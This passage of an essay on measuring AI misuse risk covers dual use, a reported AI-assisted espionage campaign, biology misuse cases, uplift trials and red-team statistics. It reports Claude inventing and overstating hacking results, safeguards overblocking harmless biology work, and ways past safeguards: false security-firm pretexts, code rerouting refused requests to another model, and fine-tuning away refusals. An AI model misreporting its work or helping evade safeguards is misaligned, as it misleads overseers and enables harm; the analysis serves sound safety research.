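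Someone following the hobby closely could have seen the change coming. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, described one volunteer's project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2* in late 2025. The share of matching code rose from 20% to 25% in about 75 days. After the volunteer switched to a newer model and coding agent, it rose to 45% in the next 15 days, about 20 times as fast, although the agent did the easiest functions first. This early sign was public ten months before decomp.dev closed. But to use such signs, a developer would have to watch many small communities without knowing which mattered, and the stakes in this one were modest.

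### Dual use and missing context

Knowledge or skill is dual-use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Botulinum toxin is a standard example, since several countries pursued it as a weapon and doctors now use tiny amounts to treat migraines. Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report* quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who prefers the term "multi-use" because the same biological research can serve civilian science, commerce, defence or attack.

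Dual use makes it hard to find misuse by examining a model's answers, because the difference between a good use and a bad one may lie entirely outside them. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this argument in general terms, using the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder about a deadline, while the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails at all.

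Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most questions from a would-be bioterrorist would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it gave no help. With disinformation, a model could truthfully summarise news stories and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. Defences against misuse should therefore sit mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners that block harmful links.

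In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional assessment of a product in its setting "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", since researchers look for dangers such as bomb-making advice without considering a specific application.

An objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some outputs are dangerous in almost any context, such as complete instructions for making a pandemic virus. Very few people have a good reason to need them, and a single misuse could be catastrophic. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its setting, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

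The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children. They also discuss intimate images of adults, where a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. Many developers refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this worthwhile because the burden on legitimate users is acceptable, whereas refusing all requests to write emails would burden them too much. By this reasoning, a model can sensibly refuse a request without knowing the context if the possible harm is great enough and few legitimate users would lose out.

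A developer can write a useful list of outputs that its model should almost never produce, but the list won't cover misuse that relies only on ordinary help. Requests that are harmless one by one can add up to harmful help. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with military and civilian uses despite European trade controls. The buyer asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic says "seem individually mundane".

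Whoever runs a model has more context than the model has in a single conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is much easier to identify afterwards, from hundreds of requests by one account, than by judging each request as it arrives. Anthropic identified the two best-documented groups of cases partly this way.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

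People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical phase, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available security tools, and its own software mainly connected these tools to Claude.

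Much of this looked like security testing, which companies routinely pay for. Testers look for weaknesses in a client's network and try to exploit them, and the main difference between their work and a crime is the client's permission. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and each task seemed reasonable on its own. Claude could not check whether the targets had agreed.

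The group's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than people can type. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts disputed how independently the model had worked. The figure of 80 to 90% depends partly on what counts as work. The few minutes a person spent approving an attack might matter more than hours of scanning. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

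*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had reached them. The article also finds the claims unsurprising, since programmers already used Claude Code widely to work faster. If that is right, the case is a good example of dual use, because the attackers got roughly the same benefit from the model as its ordinary customers.

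The dispute over autonomy matters more for judging the severity of misuse than for identifying it. Even if people did half the work, the route existed, and others soon followed it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly available software reproduced much of it. In terms of the arithmetic, one route became several as new actors took it up. Anthropic also found that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it.

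### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and the details of the techniques. The "filter" in the table is a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations for dangerous biology.

| Case | What the users did | What looked legitimate | How Anthropic detected or stopped it |
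|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sought help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | The virus is a public health problem with no licensed treatment | The filter blocked the requests, which led to an investigation |
| 2 | Planned bird flu experiments over several weeks | The user had a credible institution, and the results could help identify dangerous natural strains | Anthropic found the user, who had hidden their location, in May 2026 |
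| 3 | Had Claude draft a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken a virus | The filter allowed it, but the account belonged to a reseller with links to a banned network |
| 4 | Built a collection of venom toxins and software to optimise them | The aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants | The filter allowed most of it, and Anthropic banned the account for evading regional limits |
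| 5 | Redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme | Most of the aims were medical | The filter allowed most of it, and Anthropic banned the account for breaking its regional rules |

In the first case, the requests came through a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to another company's model. Claude had written much of the code for this rerouting, because the platform's developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The biology risk therefore depended partly on help with programming, and a team that assessed each field separately could easily miss that connection. The operator also regained access within days of the ban.

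The filter worked as Anthropic intended in the first two cases. In the second, it confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged mainly clerical. It let the work through in the other three because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and these users were trained scientists studying new compounds or ways to weaken a virus. Knowing which gene helps a virus evade the immune system is equally useful for weakening and strengthening it. The objection to Narayanan and Kapoor thus fits the first two cases fairly well, and their argument fits the last three.

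Nobody has shown that any of the five belonged to a weapons programme, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It also notes that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as in the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If scientists cannot tell what their work is for, a model has little chance of identifying its purpose from their questions.

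Koblentz told Gounder that it was impossible to tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a state weapons programme. Studying the pathogens is not suspicious in itself, because they occur naturally and threaten public health. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge a case, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had an active programme.

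Users' efforts to hide can also be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in a blocked country might hide simply to get the best available tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already had. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this reading. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

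Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting limits who can use these capabilities, so the developer has fewer possible misuse routes to consider. But it cannot control what a vetted scientist's employer will do with the results, and it doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

### Whether severe harms share a few hard steps

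The strongest reply to the third premise is that developers can work backwards from severe harms, as with a fishbone diagram, and block the few hard steps that the routes share. But if 1% of the 34,200 routes did not include those steps, 342 would remain open.

The case for watching for the physical steps of an attack is strong in biology when the attacker is a novice. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already easy to find, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Almost any biological attack involves some version of these steps, and suppliers and laboratories can watch for them without knowing which model an attacker used or what the attacker asked it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor were judging much weaker models than today's, and experiments are needed to measure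 how much a model helps a novice with these steps.

It works less well for professionals. The bird flu researcher in the second case probably had physical access to virus samples, and the grant application in the third described high-containment laboratories. Handling a virus is routine for such people. A model could save them time on study design, data analysis and the choice of experiments, so it may help them most at a step that a developer worried about novices would ignore. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the chief threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Anthropic's five cases, however, all involved working scientists. But there are far fewer laboratories able to do such work than potential novices, so governments can at least watch the institutions.

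Cyberattacks have recognisable stages too. An attacker has to get into a network, gain wider access and take or damage something. MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing public database, catalogues the techniques attackers use. Anthropic compared it with 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages. A lack of skill would once have stopped many attackers at those stages.

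An attacker also has many ways to complete each stage and can easily try another, since software needs no rare materials or laboratory. The September 2026 report describes a group linked to Russian espionage whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it when they did, so blocking one technique delays such a group for less time than it used to.

A developer can make a fairly complete list of the stages of a cyberattack, but not of the ways to carry out each stage. The list of stages is enough to organise defences around monitoring, access limits and quick repairs, which work against many techniques at once. But a developer can't use it to predict which attackers a new model will help most, because that depends on which stage each attacker is stuck at.

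## Measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons

Researchers can learn which steps slow people down by watching them work. But the argument's fourth premise is that even when a team knows a misuse route, it has trouble measuring how much a model helps someone follow it. Biological weapons are a good test of this premise because researchers have run trials in this area since 2023. They can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they ask volunteers to write plans for experts to grade, or to do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

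### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources available. Researchers usually measure it by splitting people into two groups at random, giving the model to only one group, and comparing how many succeed. They can express the result in two ways:

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

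ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

People without the model can still use other resources, and this baseline affects how much the model appears to help. The table gives invented success rates for a harmless laboratory task.

| People tested | Internet only | Earlier model | New model | Expert's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4% | 9% | 12% | 30% |
| Trained biologists | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

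How much the new model appears to help depends on the comparison. It triples the novices' success rate compared with the internet alone, but adds only three percentage points compared with the earlier model. Novices who use it do less than half as well as novices with an expert beside them.

The answer also depends on who takes part. The new model multiplies the biologists' success rate by only 1.5, but that adds 20 successes per hundred biologists, compared with eight per hundred novices. To estimate the risk from either figure, a developer would need to know how many novices and how many biologists might attempt an attack, and no trial can measure that.

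### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what people could already do with existing tools. It is a sensible basis for deciding about a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI reasoned this way when it compared gpt-oss with rival open models.

The small steps that OpenAI's researchers warned about can add up because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose novices succeed 4% of the time with the internet alone, and each new model raises the previous rate by 30%. The rates would be 5.2%, 6.8%, 8.8%, 11.4% and 14.9%. Every developer could truthfully report a modest marginal effect, yet after five releases novices would succeed almost four times as often as at the start.

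Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. That baseline is becoming artificial, since search engines now put AI answers above their results and researchers have to block those answers. A developer also can't use it to work out what its own release would change. Developers therefore need both comparisons, the fixed baseline to track the total risk and the other to judge the release.

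### Grading written plans

The research organisation RAND published one of the first such studies in January 2024. Teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts graded how feasible the plans were. Average grades were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models sometimes refused to answer, so the exercise partly measured their safeguards.

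OpenAI reported a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, but with only about 25 biologists and 25 students in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

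Models then improved quickly on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

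These studies measured knowledge and planning. A person who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out, and only a laboratory study could test that.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

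The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, so that the groups would start out equal. Participants then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

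The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers commonly use.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
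| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 1, which would mean no effect, so none of the differences is statistically significant. But the interval for the main outcome is so wide that the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, five without models and four with them, so one more success in either group would have shifted the result noticeably.

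Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, far more than did. Specialists and experienced forecasters whom they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI models completed the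 cell-growing task, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this a positive trend. That seems fair, although much of the support comes from analyses of partial progress, and an attacker can make more progress and still fail to make a weapon.

The trial was easier than an attack in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

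### Wrong advice

Some people took the trial as evidence that novices lack hands-on skills that no chatbot can provide, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out which explanation fitted better.

DNA assembly was the one task in which the group with models did worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so the practical work appeared to be the main obstacle.

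Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 people had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people chose the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more chose the right materials but an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did succeed in the practical work, about twice the 21% success rate that the original coding implied.

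If all 60 had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate probably overstates how much the models could help, because people who recognised the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Novices are likely to ask such questions, so this improvement may matter more than a higher score on questions written by experts. The reanalysis makes it more likely that newer models provide greater uplift, but it doesn't measure that uplift because it didn't put any new volunteers in a laboratory.

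### Results that arrive late

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The timetable was acceptable by the standards of medical research, but by publication developers had replaced most of the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

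Cybersecurity has the same problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, ending about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A late result can still serve as a baseline from a known date, and researchers can ask each new model the participants' original questions, as the SecureBio and RAND team did. This costs much less than another eight-week laboratory study, although it can't show what a person would have done with the better answer.

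Forecasts can fill some of the gap, but the forecasters surveyed for this trial overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore expected danger to rise less than novices' laboratory skill, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles and most people with the skill have no wish to cause an outbreak.

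### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down and usually learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making biological weapons depends on it, a model that only supplies text can't help a novice much. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biodefence researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programmes with money, equipment and trained scientists still struggled because expertise was hard to transfer between people and organisations.

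The trial gives this view some support. About 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks, whether or not they had AI. Participants also preferred videos, which show a technique, to chatbots, which describe it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier to biological misuse. They say the term groups together skills that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn routine hands-on techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but contend that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

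Many people already have laboratory skills. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these people had teachers, so the figures are weaker evidence of what someone working alone could do. But they undermine any defence that relies on a shortage of people with laboratory training.

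The results of the cell-growing task also support SecureBio's position. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. According to the reanalysis, some failures that looked like clumsiness resulted from bad advice. Still, 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice failed at the practical stage or ran out of time.

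The two sides mainly disagree about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. If the simplest path needs only routine techniques, the trial suggests that many novices could learn some of them within weeks. If it needs expert judgement, a model would have to supply that judgement in conversation with someone who may not know what to ask. Public trials use harmless substitutes and can't show which is true. The people who could best answer the question have good reasons not to publish the details.

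### Safeguards without proof

AI companies had to act before they had the results of such trials. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections called ASL-3, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. For earlier models, Anthropic had clearly ruled out that they were dangerous enough to need these protections. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was that dangerous.

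OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach its "High" level for biology. In July, OpenAI wrote in the system card for ChatGPT agent, which describes the product's tests and safeguards, that it would treat the launch as High although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made the same decision for its reasoning model GPT-5-thinking in August.

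The 2025 standard reverses the usual burden of proof, so a small and inconclusive study leads to more protection. A company that waits for evidence of danger can release a model without safeguards whenever its studies are too small to find anything. Erring toward protection is reasonable when the possible harm is a pandemic and a mistaken precaution results in a blocked question.

How strict the standard is depends on how large an increase a company wants to rule out. Suppose a company requires safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' chances of completing the core tasks. The Active Site trial couldn't rule out a doubling, because its interval runs up to 2.62. If the threshold were a fivefold increase, the trial would rule it out, though only for those models, tasks and participants. OpenAI's word "meaningfully" doesn't give a number, so two companies could draw opposite conclusions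 from the same trial.

Precaution also hinders legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the safeguards had been stopping so much harmless work. The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the original safeguards obstructed a lot of legitimate work, but Anthropic could correct this within months. A company that released a dangerous model without safeguards might not be able to correct its mistake, particularly if it had published the weights.

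The standard has since spread to cyberattacks. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

### The 2026 system cards

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. The open question had become whether they had reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons and models that can do the work of expert researchers or greatly speed it up.

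In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty.

Anthropic did not apply the 2025 standard to CB-2 in the same way, since a company required to rule out the higher level would struggle to do so with a judgement this unclear. gentic.news argues that such gaps in measurement bias companies towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold. But it notes that Anthropic introduced protections for both levels anyway, so the formal decision may have mattered less than it seems.

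Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. In system card results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), experts used the model on demanding research tasks with a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

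The two scores measure different things, so a model can save experts more and more time on reading and calculation while their final plan remains unlikely to work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at both tasks but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. SecureBio regards similar expert judgement as the real barrier.

The estimate of 15 days is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because it comes from graders imagining how long the work would have taken. When participants imagined the same thing, 27 of 32 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Such impressions call for caution, because during the eight-week Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

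Anthropic also used a control group in written tests for Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. These gains may matter more than novices' results if the most likely users are working scientists, as in the biology cases that Anthropic reported in September. Such scientists already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked, so a written test probably leaves out less of what they could do.

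Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not reach CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as reaching it. He compares the steady rise in scores to water slowly heating around a frog, and doubts that the current tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

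## What testing can say about dangers not yet found

Mowshowitz's doubt that current tests would catch a sudden change is relevant to the argument's fifth premise, that a finite number of tests cannot show that a danger is absent. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon even once, testers know that it can, but after a thousand refusals a slightly different request might still succeed. Testers can still calculate how much uncertainty remains after tests that find no danger, and the amount depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

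### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, where a failure is any output that the testers have defined as dangerous. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen none can ask how large *p* could be before such luck becomes implausible. By convention, they put the limit at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

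Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If testers run *n* trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 such trials, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and they resemble the ones in the test, up to 100,000 of them could fail every day. To bring that limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million trials without a failure.

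Most real requests have nothing to do with weapons, so the testers also have to specify which requests the limit covers. If they tested only questions about weapons, and one real request in 10,000 is about weapons, the same 3,000 trials would be consistent with up to ten failures a day.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases do not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule gives only an upper limit on the true rate, which may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that using this limit to describe how common a side effect is can make it seem more common than it is.

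Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that critics sometimes go too far in calling AI safety tests almost worthless. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
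| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Testing a model on it would almost always expose a failure that happens once in 100 requests, but would almost always miss one that happens once in 10,000. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures, so the fifth premise matters little in practice for them. For the rarest failures, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

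One alternative is a campaign by skilled attackers who adapt as they go. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. But testers can learn the 90% figure only by running the campaign on models they know are dangerous. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report the success rate.

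### Estimating the chance of a new kind of finding

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers have already defined. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, also needs to know whether it should expect kinds of failure that it has not yet seen. It can estimate this from its own records with a formula by Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all findings

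Suppose a red team has made 200 findings and sorted them into kinds, 18 of which have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 18/200, or 9%. Any of the 200 findings could have come last, and it would then have been new only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 18 of them. The estimate assumes that the next finding arises in the same way as the earlier ones.

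According to *STADS* (2018), Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. The paper applies it to software testing, where security researchers feed a program many generated inputs and want to know how likely the next one is to reveal something new. *STADS* also cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* findings, so with 200 findings the typical error is less than about seven percentage points.

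A guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is more cautious. It holds at a chosen confidence level, however common or rare the different kinds are. At 95% confidence with 200 findings, the estimate could be off by up to 36 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind could be as high as 45%. With 20,000 findings, the possible error falls to under four points.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain or how bad they are. The 9% could represent one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning, treats the choice of categories as a key step. A team that files phishing emails to nurses separately from phishing emails to accountants will have more kinds with a single example. If it merged related kinds until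 only six had a single example, the estimate would drop to 3%, even though the model had not changed.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of requests as future use, and that the model stays the same.

Test prompts are often not independent, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics:

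effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and *ρ* measures how strongly the results within a family are correlated. If 3,000 prompts consist of 120 families of 25, and *ρ* is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 880 independent trials. The ceiling rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300, or about 340,000 failures a day in the earlier example. This is an approximation, but any positive correlation raises the ceiling.

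A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that every model it tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated a prompt, and that three or fewer attempts were too few to rule out failures. Published results do not always make clear what the testers counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

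The mix of requests is a bigger problem for misuse, because attackers search for requests that work. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's refusals. A random test of 3,000 wordings has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and such wordings are indeed rare, as the formula implies. But an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate in real use then depends on how well attackers search and how quickly they share what they find. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness, because once a developer has blocked the kinds of failure its red team found, attackers have a strong incentive to look for the others.

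The remaining assumption fails when someone modifies the model. OpenAI's researchers cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss to nearly zero with further training, so 3,000 refusals recorded beforehand would not show how the altered model behaves. The formulas remain useful for a closed model with ordinary users, but a developer that publishes a model's weights is testing only one of the versions that people will run.

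### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

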